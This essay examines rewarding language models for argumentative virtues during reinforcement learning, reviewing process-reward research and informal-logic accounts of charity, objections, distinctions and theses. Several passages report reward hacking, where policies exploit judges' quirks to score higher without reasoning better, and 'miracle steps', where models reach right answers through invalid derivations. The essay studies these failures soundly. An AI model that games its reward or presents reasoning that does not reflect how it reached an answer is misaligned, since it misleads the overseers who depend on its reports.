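# Rewarding charity, anticipated objections and other argumentative virtues in AI training

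## What is a process reward, and why would philosophy need one?

Argumentative virtues are stable tendencies to argue well by restating an opponent's view fairly, raising the objections a critic would raise, keeping distinct ideas apart, and saying plainly what one is defending. Teachers of philosophy and writing have long tried to instil them in students, and AI developers now have a reason to care about them too. Much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning came from training on problems whose answers a program can check, but philosophical questions have no such answers. One proposal is to reward a model for how it argues, regardless of what it concludes. This could produce better reasoning or only text that looks well reasoned, and which one results depends a good deal on how the rewards work.

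### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes text piece by piece, assigning probabilities to the pieces that could come next. It first learns these probabilities from a huge body of existing writing. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge gives each answer a number, called the reward. In the most common method today, the training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that prompt, then adjusts the model to make writing like the above-average answers more probable and writing like the below-average answers less probable. Over many thousands of prompts, this changes the model's habits considerably. Because the policy never receives an explanation of why an answer scored well, it gets better at whatever actually raises the reward.

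The judge can be a person, a program or another model. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* distinguishes two established methods. In one, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as the reward. In the other, the reward comes from a fixed rule, such as whether code passes its tests or a number matches the correct answer. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned judge, which is why developers could run this kind of training at large scale, but it only works for tasks whose results a program can check.

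### Outcome and process

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two on a task in ordinary language, using school arithmetic problems. They counted two kinds of error: wrong final answers, and solutions with a right final answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

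In one of their math problems, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers alone correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get twelve, which is the right answer, so an outcome reward gives the solution full credit despite the false step.

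The two kinds of training produced nearly the same accuracy on final answers. The model trained on answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate complete human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But the first model made more mistakes in its reasoning. Among the problems each model answered correctly, about 20% of the first model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with about 11% of the second's. Those two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, but the gap persisted when Uesato and colleagues added a trained model to pick the best of many solutions.

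In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to harder mathematics with far more data. People labelled some 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers trained a judge on those labels. The judge then picked the most promising of many candidate solutions to each test problem. Its pick was correct 78% of the time, well above the rate for a judge trained only on whether final answers were right. On recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen, the step-trained judge scored 73% and the other 64%. Lightman and colleagues explain that a wrong final answer shows only that a solution contains an error, while step labels show where the error is. They did not train a policy against their judge, and they said it was unknown how far the result would carry beyond mathematics.

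Human step labels are expensive, and a judge trained on them can be exploited. As *VeriGate* (2026) notes, a policy trained directly against such a judge can learn to exploit its quirks and score higher without reasoning better, which is called reward hacking. Some current work therefore tries to do without the labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to reward a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeds, with the ability to check individual steps emerging as a by-product. The method relies on the validity of the steps determining the outcome, and on somebody knowing the outcome. These conditions hold in algebra but not in philosophy, so the method doesn't help there.

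### Right answers from bad reasoning

Process rewards would matter less if outcome rewards produced sound reasoning anyway. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected solutions with correct final answers from a small model trained on mathematics problems with outcome rewards, and had people check the working. The faults fell into six types. Some solutions tested a few cases and declared a general rule. Some divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero. Others assumed something true without proving it, such as that a triangle was equilateral. Some contained errors that didn't affect the result, and some reached the answer by numerical luck, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In the sixth type, the "miracle step" of the paper's title, the derivation wanders or breaks down and then the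 correct expression simply appears.

To find out where the correct answer comes from, the researchers made the model answer at once, with no working, and looked at its 64 most probable answers. For the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, the correct answer was among them 83% of the time, against 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty solution. The model often had access to the answer before it began to derive anything, quite possibly because it had met the problem in its original training text. Mang and colleagues claim only a correlation. Whatever the cause, the model can reach the answer without going through the argument, and outcome training rewards this as much as a valid derivation.

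Their remedy was a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, wrote one for each problem, with items such as checking that an operation is permissible or linking each step to the one before. A smaller model learned to score whole solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10, and that score replaced the outcome reward. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. In one set of competition problems, the share with at least one correct and soundly argued solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118 as solutions grew longer and more explicit.

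That is strong evidence that a reward for reasoning can change reasoning. One modest worry is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the smaller judge, and also judged which final solutions were sound. The researchers checked its verdicts against human experts and found close agreement, with no bias towards the rubric-trained model. It matters more for philosophy that they used an answer key to screen the rubrics before training, discarding every problem on which Gemini's own solution disagreed with the known answer.

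### Questions with no answer key

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful definition of the questions for which no such screening is possible. A conceptual question has no accessible true answer to check against and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Examples include whether humans have free will and whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that brings about the most welfare) is the best moral theory. Whether a certain compound causes cancer is not a conceptual question, however hard it may be to find out.

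An outcome reward for contested philosophical questions would need someone to decide which answers count as correct. If a developer chose "utilitarianism is false", training would make the model more likely to reach that conclusion, whether by good arguments or bad ones, and the reward would measure agreement with the developer. Using a panel of philosophers would only replace one person's opinion with a majority's.

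Cooper and colleagues propose to judge the arguments. Say Alice puts forward utilitarianism. Bob could reply that people's moral reactions to cases like the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of welfare are infinite. Both replies are sensible, but if Alice has said that she is only concerned with finite cases, the point about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant. If she has already dealt with the theory's counterintuitive verdicts, merely citing the trolley problem loses most of its force. Alice and Bob can agree on all of this while disagreeing about utilitarianism. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, similarly describes such domains as ones where people contest the conclusion but can still judge the individual argument.

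Cooper and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical justification for this claim. They observe that few large philosophical debates have ever ended, but that both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and that textbooks therefore teach arguments. This is a fair description of how people practise philosophy. They also claim that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions, but their support for this is weaker. They point out that people reach philosophical conclusions through arguments, which is true, but nobody can check how often those conclusions are right.

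The general case for process rewards predates this dataset. Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, argues that when we can't check outcomes, we can still check whether the work has the right structure. One of its examples is the dating of the first stone tools. Archaeologists trust their date, although nobody can go back and look, because they can reason about the age of the sediment in which the tools lay.

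The comparison with archaeology, though, makes philosophy's methods seem better supported than they are. Archaeologists can trust their methods for dating sediment because the underlying physics has passed many tests elsewhere. Philosophical methods have no comparable record of success, which is partly implied by defining conceptual questions as those without an accepted method. A process reward in mathematics rewards steps known to preserve truth, whereas one in philosophy would reward features that experienced people associate with good thinking, and those people might be wrong.

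### Two things called "process"

Before answering, a current reasoning model usually writes out long preliminary work, including false starts and corrections, which the user may never read. People use a model's "process" to mean this private reasoning, but also the argument in the finished text. In a mathematics solution the two are similar, since the solution is more or less the working. They can differ greatly in an essay, where a model may settle on a conclusion early, or start out inclined toward it, and then write a balanced discussion that arrives there.

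Even the private reasoning is only text, and Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written steps need not represent the computation inside the network that produces the answer. The miracle steps illustrate this, because the answer seems to have come from somewhere other than the written derivation.

Criteria for argumentative virtue usually apply to the finished text. A reader can check whether an essay answers the strongest objection to its thesis without knowing how the essay was written. For many purposes it is right to judge the text alone, because an argument's quality depends only on its premises and inferences, and readers have only the text to go on. But a virtue is a tendency in the arguer. A charitable paragraph is evidence of a charitable habit of thought, and the strength of that evidence may change once a model is being trained to produce charitable paragraphs.

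### From criteria to a number

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so someone has to turn a verdict on an essay into one. The usual way is a rubric reward. A model judge, which is a language model given this task, goes through a list of criteria and decides for each whether it holds of the text. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in a form that covers both merits and faults. In slightly simplified notation it is

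$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d} |w_k|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of criteria in the rubric and $k$ indexes them. The weight $w_k$ is positive if criterion $k$ describes something desirable and negative if it describes a fault, and its size $|w_k|$ is how much the criterion matters. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the text meets the criterion's description and 0 if not. The numerator adds $|w_k|$ for each merit present and each fault avoided. Dividing by the total weight keeps $R$ between 0 and 1, so that scores are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

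An invented rubric for an essay on utilitarianism might give weight 2 to stating a clear thesis, 4 to raising and answering a serious objection, 2 to drawing a needed distinction, and −4 to misrepresenting an opposing view. The absolute weights total 12, and an essay earns the last 4 points by avoiding the misrepresentation. An essay that states a clear thesis and answers a serious objection, but draws no distinction and caricatures its opponents, scores (2 + 4)/12, or 0.5. Without the caricature, it would score (2 + 4 + 4)/12, or about 0.83.

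A blank page scores 4/12 because it misrepresents nobody. The first three items are presence-based, meaning that a text must include something to meet them, while the last is absence-based and only requires leaving something out. Training compares answers to the same prompt with one another, so if every essay in the group avoids caricature, the last item adds the same amount to every score and the policy learns nothing from it. Verdicts are also all or nothing, so once the judge accepts an objection as serious and answered, a perfunctory treatment gets the same 4 points as a searching one.

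### Rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rewards of this kind outside mathematics and code. They gathered about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each prompt based on a reference answer. Each criterion had a label, which they converted into a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional. "Pitfall" criteria, weighted 0.9, covered faults but were worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), so the arithmetic is the same as in the formula above. The model they trained was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

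The researchers tried two ways of computing the score. In one, the judge ruled on each criterion separately, and the score was a weighted sum of the rulings. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. The overall mark worked somewhat better. Compared with a policy trained with a judge that marked out of ten without a rubric, it brought a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is arguably stronger evidence, because those questions have right answers. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, and the researchers used the same GPT-4o-mini as judge there, so training and test had much in common.

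A further experiment used HealthBench conversations for training and kept 1,000 others for the test. Gunjal and colleagues varied what the judge had to go on:

| What the judge used during training | Score on the held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| No criteria, overall mark only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
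| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The third row gives some reason to think the method could work in philosophy, since a rubric written without a reference answer still did much better than an unguided overall mark. But about a third of the gain is lost without the reference answer, perhaps because some criteria check for a specific correct answer. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, and an essential criterion is that the response recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. A chemistry rubric requires the response to say that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. These criteria are outcome rewards inside a rubric. A rubric for an essay on free will can't include one unless its author has already decided the question.

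The researchers also tried using the same list of general criteria for every prompt, with equally weighted items such as "response is concise". This did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because, they explain, general criteria miss what a particular question demands and how answers to it typically fail. The virtues of argument are usually stated just as generally. An essay on any subject can include an objection, for example. A more specific criterion could name the objection that an essay on a given question has to address, and if Cooper and colleagues are right, people who disagree about the answer could often still agree on which objection that is. Good criteria for faults may be harder to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall items, the score did not change, and they suspect that the models writing the rubrics were poor at predicting how answers would go wrong.

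Nobody has yet shown that such a reward works for conceptual questions. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report on teaching a model to rate philosophical critiques as experts do, describes training a policy against that judge as the next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major obstacle. The criteria used in medicine and science were backed by known facts. It is still an open question whether criteria for charity, anticipated objections, precise distinctions and a clear thesis can serve as an effective reward without such facts.

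## What do charity, anticipated objections, precise distinctions and a clear thesis require?

A criterion such as "represents the opposing view fairly" is useful only if the judge can tell fair from unfair, and philosophers disagree about what counts as fair more than most writing guides suggest. Much of their discussion belongs to informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary speech and writing. Each of the four virtues has a purpose in that field, and each can be taken far enough to defeat it.

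### Charity as a rule for interpreters

The principle of charity began as advice on working out what a speaker means. In 1959 the philosopher Neil Wilson imagined a man called Charles who says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction and married Boadicea. Wilson proposed that we take Charles to mean the person who makes the most of these statements true. That person is Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong about the marriage. W. V. O. Quine applied the idea to translating a wholly unfamiliar language. He thought that if a translation makes the speakers sound absurd, the translator has probably made a mistake. Donald Davidson went further and argued that we can't understand other people at all unless we count them right about most things.

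In *A New Approach to Charity* (1987), the Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier separates this from charity in criticism. A newspaper reader already knows the language and most of what a columnist means. The remaining questions are smaller, such as whether a passage is an argument, how strongly to take the word "every", or whether the writer relies on an unstated premise. A critic who answers them ungenerously still understands the column, so charity in criticism needs its own justification.

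Michael Scriven, whose account Govier treats as the classic one, gave two reasons for charity. It is fair to the author, and it saves the critic work, because an opponent can easily repair an argument that the critic attacked in a weak form. Jonathan Adler added that a stronger version of an argument is a more severe test of whether the line of reasoning fails.

Govier doubts that any of these reasons supports charity in general. Her example is a 1984 column about Olympic boycotts, in which William Gold wrote that the nuclear weapons then in place "will not disappear". He could have meant that they would never disappear, or only that they would not disappear soon. The cautious reading is more plausible, but Gold had perhaps 100,000 readers, and some of them might accept the cautious claim and come away believing the bold one. Govier argues that a critic who also has an audience ought to point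 out the ambiguity rather than quietly choose the better reading.

Her own justification is that people who offer arguments are normally trying to give good reasons for things they believe, so we should presume that they are until we have evidence otherwise. This supports what she calls moderate charity. When the wording, the context and what we know of the author leave several readings equally open, we should choose the one that makes the best argument. For example, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada once claimed that reactor waste could be stored "safely" underground. Under moderate charity, we take him to mean that the risk is small and acceptable, since hardly anything is free of risk. Moderate charity is much less help to a man who writes to a newspaper that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at the zoo were unfriendly to him. The word "because" is good evidence that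 he really is generalising from one bad visit.

Under strong charity, a critic makes an argument as rational as possible even where the text points the other way. Govier objects that this hides real mistakes. It also tends to turn other people into copies of the critic, who can only judge what is rational by her own standards. Govier notes that people who recommend "steelmanning", or restating an opponent's case in its strongest form, usually have strong charity in mind. Strong charity is useful for finding out whether a conclusion is true, whoever argued for it. In *A Dialogic Exercise*, a dialogue Govier wrote on the same question, one speaker has this aim and can add any evidence he likes, but the improved argument is then his own. Govier remarks in *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity* that one could add enough premises to the surviving fragments of Heraclitus to impress a modern philosopher,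 but the result would not be an analysis of Heraclitus.

A writer answering someone's argument reconstructs it charitably by restating it in the strongest form that is still faithful to it. Strength and faithfulness can conflict, and Govier complains that textbooks recommend both but give little guidance on what to do in that case.

### Letting the opponent judge

Two well-known tests let the people who hold a view judge whether a critic has stated it fairly. Daniel Dennett took the first from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, and The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) quotes Dennett's version, known as Rapoport's rules. The critic should first restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target wishes they had put it that way. The critic should then list any points of agreement, especially those that aren't widely shared, and then mention anything they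 have learned from the target. The critic may object only after doing all this. Dennett recommends this partly because people listen better to criticism from someone who has plainly understood them.

The first rule is the hardest part, since anyone can list agreements and offer thanks. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, says that scholars almost never follow it and that doing so may often not be worth the effort, though he finds it very helpful when he wants a quick impression of an unfamiliar debate. The rule also requires more than accuracy. People may be grateful for a restatement because it is better than anything they said, and their gratitude is then poor evidence that it is faithful. When the opponent is present, the critic can ask whether the restatement is faithful. Pruś and Sikora (2023), in *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, set out steps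 that participants can take during a discussion to make sure they understand each other.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the other test in a 2011 post for Econlib, an economics website. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested testing this by joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do.

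Caplan regards passing the test as a sign of objectivity and wisdom. One of his readers objected that a person can parrot an argument without understanding why anybody accepts its premises. Another suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool liberals more easily than conservatives, which is a good reason to choose judges from the side being imitated, as Caplan did. Failing the test may not mean much either. A scientist who is right about climate change may never have learned any of the many incompatible wrong views well enough to imitate it. A language model has learned from the writing of every camp, so passing would be weaker evidence of good judgment for a model than for Krugman.

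### Straw men and iron men

In *Don't Feed the Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) divide the straw man, the familiar failure of charity, into three kinds. In the textbook kind, the critic distorts what someone said. For example, a philosopher suggests that her professional association amend its stressful system of job interviews, and a colleague replies that abandoning the system would be a mistake. In a "weak man", the critic accurately quotes a real argument but picks the worst one available. For example, supporters of local food say that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less far and sustains local farms, and a critic shows that the savings in transport fuel are tiny and dismisses the whole movement. In a "hollow man", the critic attacks a silly position that nobody in particular holds, often introducing it with "some say".

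A judge that sees only the critic's essay may have trouble with all three. The colleague's reply about interviews sounds reasonable to anyone who didn't hear the original suggestion. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that you can detect a misrepresentation only if you know what the correct representation would be. "Some say" is also a normal way to introduce a serious objection.

In their view, distortion isn't always a fault. A music teacher who tells a pupil that his playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make him listen to his intonation. A straw man is fallacious when someone uses it to end a discussion too early and make the other person look incompetent.

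Aikin and Casey also describe the opposite mistake, the "iron man", in which a critic or ally improves a bad argument until it is no longer its author's. In a television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, after the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, had correctly said that he did. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates had fallen a great deal over Reagan's presidency as a whole. This is a much better claim than Cantor's, but Cantor hadn't made it, and substituting it made Stahl look as if she had her facts wrong.

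The blogger's case is instructive because the defence has all the marks of charity. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* (2012) makes the general point that an analyst who is charitable to one side of a dispute easily becomes uncharitable to the other. He would therefore limit charity considerably, depending on the context. Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez (2025), in *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity*, answer with Davidson's idea that without charity the parties couldn't meaningfully disagree. They accept that charity can't settle who is right. Their answer seems correct about understanding what people mean, but it leaves Lewiński's worry about evaluating their arguments mostly unanswered.

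Improving an argument can still be right. One of Aikin and Casey's students complains about John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. The student says it is impossible, because people who know nothing about themselves can't know what they would want. The professor replies that the student has raised an interesting point about how our social relations make us who we are. That stretches what the student said, but it shows him where his thought could lead. Aikin and Casey consider such generosity a mistake when the repaired argument would probably still be irrelevant or fail, when the repair takes time needed for clearly more important matters, when it encourages more bad arguments, or when it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

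### Which objections must a writer answer?

Charity concerns how a writer states an opposing view. Anticipating objections also requires finding the ones that matter and responding to them. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that. His reasons may be good, but if he can't answer the reasons on the other side, or has never heard them, he has no basis for preferring his own opinion. Mill thought people should hear these reasons from someone who believes them, because a teacher who rejects a view rarely presents it at full strength.

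Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, discusses interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people what causes unemployment, failure at school and the return of ex-prisoners to crime. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view. When asked what someone who disagreed might say, one answered that such a person would probably say the same thing. Kuhn thinks people who can't state an objection don't fully understand their own position. Someone who blames unemployment on poor education is also denying that automation or racism is the explanation, and if they have never thought of those alternatives, they don't know what they are denying.

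Ralph Johnson, one of the founders of informal logic, holds that a full argument includes replies to objections. The reasons and the conclusion form its "illative core", and the replies to objections and rival positions form its "dialectical tier". He says people argue to persuade by reasons, which they only need to do where somebody disagrees or might. Such an audience has reasons of its own, and a writer who ignores them leaves the argument incomplete. Govier adds that acceptable premises can give good support to a false conclusion, so an equally respectable argument may exist for the other side.

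In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, Johnson (2002) uses Mill's *On Liberty* as a model of how to handle objections. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they are infallible. He then imagines the reply that governments have to act on their own judgment in everything they do, and that forbidding the spread of error assumes no more infallibility than their other acts. He develops this objection at some length before he answers it. Johnson asks how Mill might have gone wrong, and arrives at three tests. The writer must choose the right objections, state them accurately, and answer them adequately. Johnson has standards for accuracy and adequacy, but calls the choice of objections uncharted territory.

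A reply to an objection is itself an argument, so if every argument needs a dialectical tier, the reply needs one too, and so do the replies to objections against it. Govier compares this regress to "a staircase that mounts forever". Johnson answered that he meant only paradigm cases of argument, though he conceded in a note that the regress might return within those cases. Adler rejected the duty altogether, mainly because it would be too demanding. Arguing is a communal activity, and other people can raise the objections a writer leaves out. In a paper of his own, Aikin defends the dialectical tier by appeal to what justifies belief. An argument can't justify a conclusion to listeners who have a good reason against it until something defeats that reason. If so, it seems natural for the duty to end when the audience has no good reasons left for doubt.

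Govier's own solution is to require only a "Good Case", which answers the significant objections. An "Exhaustive Case" answers every objection raised so far, and a new one could make it incomplete the next day. An objection can be significant because it would refute the conclusion or ruin the argument if it were correct, or because the audience takes it seriously, even if the writer thinks it silly. She considers the audience because writers who decide for themselves which objections matter are likely to favour their own side. She admits this is only a rough guide. It probably gives the audience too much weight for an essay meant to find out what is true, since a whole audience can overlook a fatal objection.

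The visible sign of anticipating objections is a paragraph that begins with something like "one might object" and ends with a reply. It fully succeeds only if the objection threatens the thesis, is stated in a form its supporters would accept, and is met by the reply. Govier stresses that the reply may be a concession, and that revising the conclusion is as proper a response as rebutting the objection. Several minor objections can crowd out the main argument, and answering them easily may lead readers to think there are no serious ones.

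### Distinctions that matter and distinctions that don't

A good distinction stops people from arguing past each other. In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James described a dispute among campers about a man who walks round a tree to get a look at a squirrel clinging to the trunk. The squirrel moves round too and always keeps the trunk between them. The campers disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, and the dispute ends once they distinguish two meanings of "going round". If it means being to the north of the squirrel, then the east, south and west, he does. If it means being in front of it, then at its side, behind it and at its other side, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

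Drawing a distinction seldom ends a philosophical dispute completely, and the principle of charity is a typical case. Scriven told critics to give "the best possible interpretation" of what they read, and Johnson complained about the work this involves when an argument is sloppy. Govier noticed in 1981 that the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that critics should read carefully and not miss irony or qualifications, which nobody disputes. It could mean that they should choose the most plausible of the readings that the text supports equally well, which is roughly what she calls moderate charity. Or it could mean that they should turn the material into the best argument they can, which is what creates all the work. She suspects that many people accept this last demand only because they confuse it with one of the others. Her distinction removes that confusion but leaves open whether critics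 should improve other people's arguments.

James also supplied a test for idle distinctions. In Johnson's paraphrase, a difference that makes no difference is no difference. Johnson applies the test to his own proposal, which counts replies to objections as part of the argument. Govier prefers to call them supplementary arguments that stand beside the main one. The distinction is idle for an essay writer, who needs the same paragraphs either way. Johnson accepts that his proposal changes little in practice, since good writers were already answering objections. He thinks it matters to theorists and textbook authors, who had defined a good argument without mentioning objections. A distinction can therefore be idle for one question and useful for another, and a judge can't tell which from the wording alone.

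Writers often signal a distinction with a phrase like "two senses of" and a pair of definitions. The distinction succeeds if some claim in the dispute is true in one sense and false or doubtful in the other, and the writer then keeps to the sense they chose. Unneeded distinctions give readers more to remember and can make an essay look more rigorous than it is. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, for example, list five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. Govier's argument depends only on the distinction between requiring evidence before calling someone irrational and requiring overwhelming evidence. Writers under pressure can also use distinctions to avoid defending a claim, by saying they only ever meant a weaker one, and can keep doing so until the claim is too weak for anyone to deny.

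### A clear thesis, and essays without one

Pryor's *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, which other universities have copied for their students, describes a philosophy paper as the reasoned defence of a claim. Reporting the writer's opinions or those of other philosophers is not enough. Harvard's *A Guide to Philosophical Writing* (2019) likewise gives defending a thesis as the general aim of every philosophy paper. *How to Write Philosophy* defines a thesis as a specific answer to the question under discussion, so "This essay examines free will" is not a thesis because it only names a topic.

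Without a clear thesis, readers can't tell which objections would be serious or which distinctions the argument needs. The usual sign of a thesis is a sentence near the beginning that starts "I shall argue that". A thesis fully succeeds only if a sensible person could deny it, the essay supports that claim and not a similar one, and the claim is no stronger than the reasons for it. Pryor advises students to be modest and make a small point well, which is sound advice partly because a bold thesis is easier to state clearly than to defend.

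This advice also comes from one tradition. George Washington University's *A Guide to Writing Philosophy Papers* warns students that its recommendations reflect its author's training in analytic philosophy, which models itself on logic, mathematics and science, and tells them to check that their instructor belongs to the same tradition. Several of Plato's early dialogues follow a different pattern. Socrates and his companions try to define courage or piety, find a fault in every definition, and stop without an answer. The reader still learns a good deal about why the obvious answers fail.

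The case for ending an essay this way is strongest when the question is hard. A writer who must state a position on the first page has a motive to treat later findings as obstacles. On many conceptual questions, the evidence doesn't favour any position strongly enough to justify stating one. Govier notes that people can use argument to explore what reasons there are for a belief they already hold. Johnson's 2002 paper ends with about ten unanswered questions, including what an objection is, and he suggests that these questions may justify his proposal even to readers who reject it.

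An exploratory essay can still have a thesis. Pryor allows students to leave questions open, provided they make clear that they are doing so on purpose. "None of these three definitions of courage works, and they fail for the same reason" is a clear claim that needs defending, although it doesn't say what courage is. An exploratory essay must be clear about how far it has got. A rubric that requires a definite answer would penalise good essays of this kind, and would favour confidence over accuracy whenever nobody knows the answer.

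### One argument, handled twice

Suppose someone writes, "We should never blame people for what they do. Nobody chooses their genes or their upbringing, and those make us who we are." Two writers each respond with an essay.

The weaker essay begins by thanking the author for a compassionate reminder that a person's background matters. It raises the objection that many people from terrible homes turn out well, and replies that these are exceptions. It distinguishes upbringing, which happens at home, from environment, which includes school and the neighbourhood. Its thesis is that blame is sometimes appropriate and sometimes not.

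Every part of this is flawed. The author said that we should never blame anyone, and the polite restatement leaves that out. The objection does not weaken the author's argument, because people who turn out well didn't choose the causes of that either, and the reply about exceptions overlooks this. The distinction makes no difference, since children choose neither their homes nor their neighbourhoods. Hardly anybody except the author would deny the thesis, and the essay never addresses the author's argument.

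The stronger essay starts by setting out the reasoning:

1. People act as they do because of who they are.
2. Genes and upbringing, which nobody chooses, make people who they are.
3. People deserve blame for an act only if they chose whatever made them act that way.
4. So nobody deserves blame for anything.

The author never states the third step, but moderate charity allows the essay to add it. The conclusion doesn't follow without something like it, and the author would have little reason to mention what nobody chooses unless choice mattered to blame. The essay doesn't add that the laws of physics determine every event. That claim might make the argument more impressive, but nothing in the passage suggests it, and adding it would turn the argument into an iron man.

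The objection is to the third step. To choose what made me who I am, I would already need a character to choose with, which I would also have to have chosen, and so on without end. No possible being could meet this condition, and we don't seem to rely on it when we excuse people. If one driver hits a cyclist because she had an unforeseeable seizure and another because he was texting, we excuse her and blame him, although neither chose their genes or upbringing. Our judgment seems to depend on whether the driver had control of the car.

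The author gives a good reply in the essay. Perhaps blame does require something impossible, in which case our ordinary practice of blaming people is entirely unfair. The texting driver had no more say in becoming careless than the other driver had in having a seizure.

It helps here to distinguish two senses of blame. Blaming someone can mean thinking that they deserve to suffer for what they did, or it can mean holding them answerable, as when we expect the texting driver to explain himself, apologise and put his phone away in future. The author's reply seriously challenges the idea that the driver deserves to suffer. It has much less force against holding him answerable, which we can justify by what it does for the cyclist and other people on the road, whoever or whatever made him careless. The essay's thesis is that the argument gives us reason to doubt that anyone deserves to suffer,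 but no reason to stop holding people answerable. This is specific enough that a critic can see where to attack it, perhaps by denying that holding someone answerable is really blame if it involves no belief about what they deserve.

A judge that checked only for the usual signs of the four virtues would score the two essays equally. To prefer the stronger one for the right reason, it would have to work out that the people who turned out well don't count against the author's claim, and nothing in the weaker essay indicates this.

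## Is arguing as a fair-minded person would the same as being fair-minded?

The stronger of the two essays on blame treats its opponent fairly. Its writer might always argue that way, or a teacher might have told them to supply the opponent's missing premise and answer the opponent's best reply. The essay would be equally good in either case, but we would expect different things from the writer's next one. A developer cares about the next essay because training is meant to change how a model writes from then on, and the training essays themselves have little value.

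### Aristotle on just acts and just people

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He then asks how this can be, since people who do just acts seem to be just already. He begins his answer by pointing out that someone can produce a grammatical sentence "by chance or at the suggestion of another", but is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge of grammar.

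Aristotle thinks being virtuous takes more than acting as a virtuous person would. The product of a craft is good or bad in itself, whatever its maker was like, but an act is done justly only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchangeable character. He says that knowledge counts for little and the other two count for everything. A learner does what a just person would do without yet doing it as a just person does, and gradually develops what is missing through repetition.

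Kotzee, Carter and Siegel's *Educating for Intellectual Virtue* summarises the philosopher Myles Burnyeat's classic account of how this happens. By repeating an act, people learn how to do it, come to see that it is good, begin to enjoy it, and end up wanting to do it because it is good. Reinforcement learning also works by repetition, and it can plainly teach a model how to do something. It is much less clear whether anything in a model corresponds to the later stages.

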